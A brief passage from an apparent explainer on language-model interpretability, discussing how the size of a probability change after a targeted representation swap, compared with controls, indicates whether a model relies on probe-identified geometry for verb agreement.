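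The size of the predicted effect also matters. If the targeted swap raises the probability of "were" from 0.30 to 0.32 and the controls leave it at 0.30, the model may use this geometry, but its choice must depend mostly on other information. If the probability rises to 0.90 and the dormant-pathway check also passes, the model relies on what the probe found for this kind of sentence.
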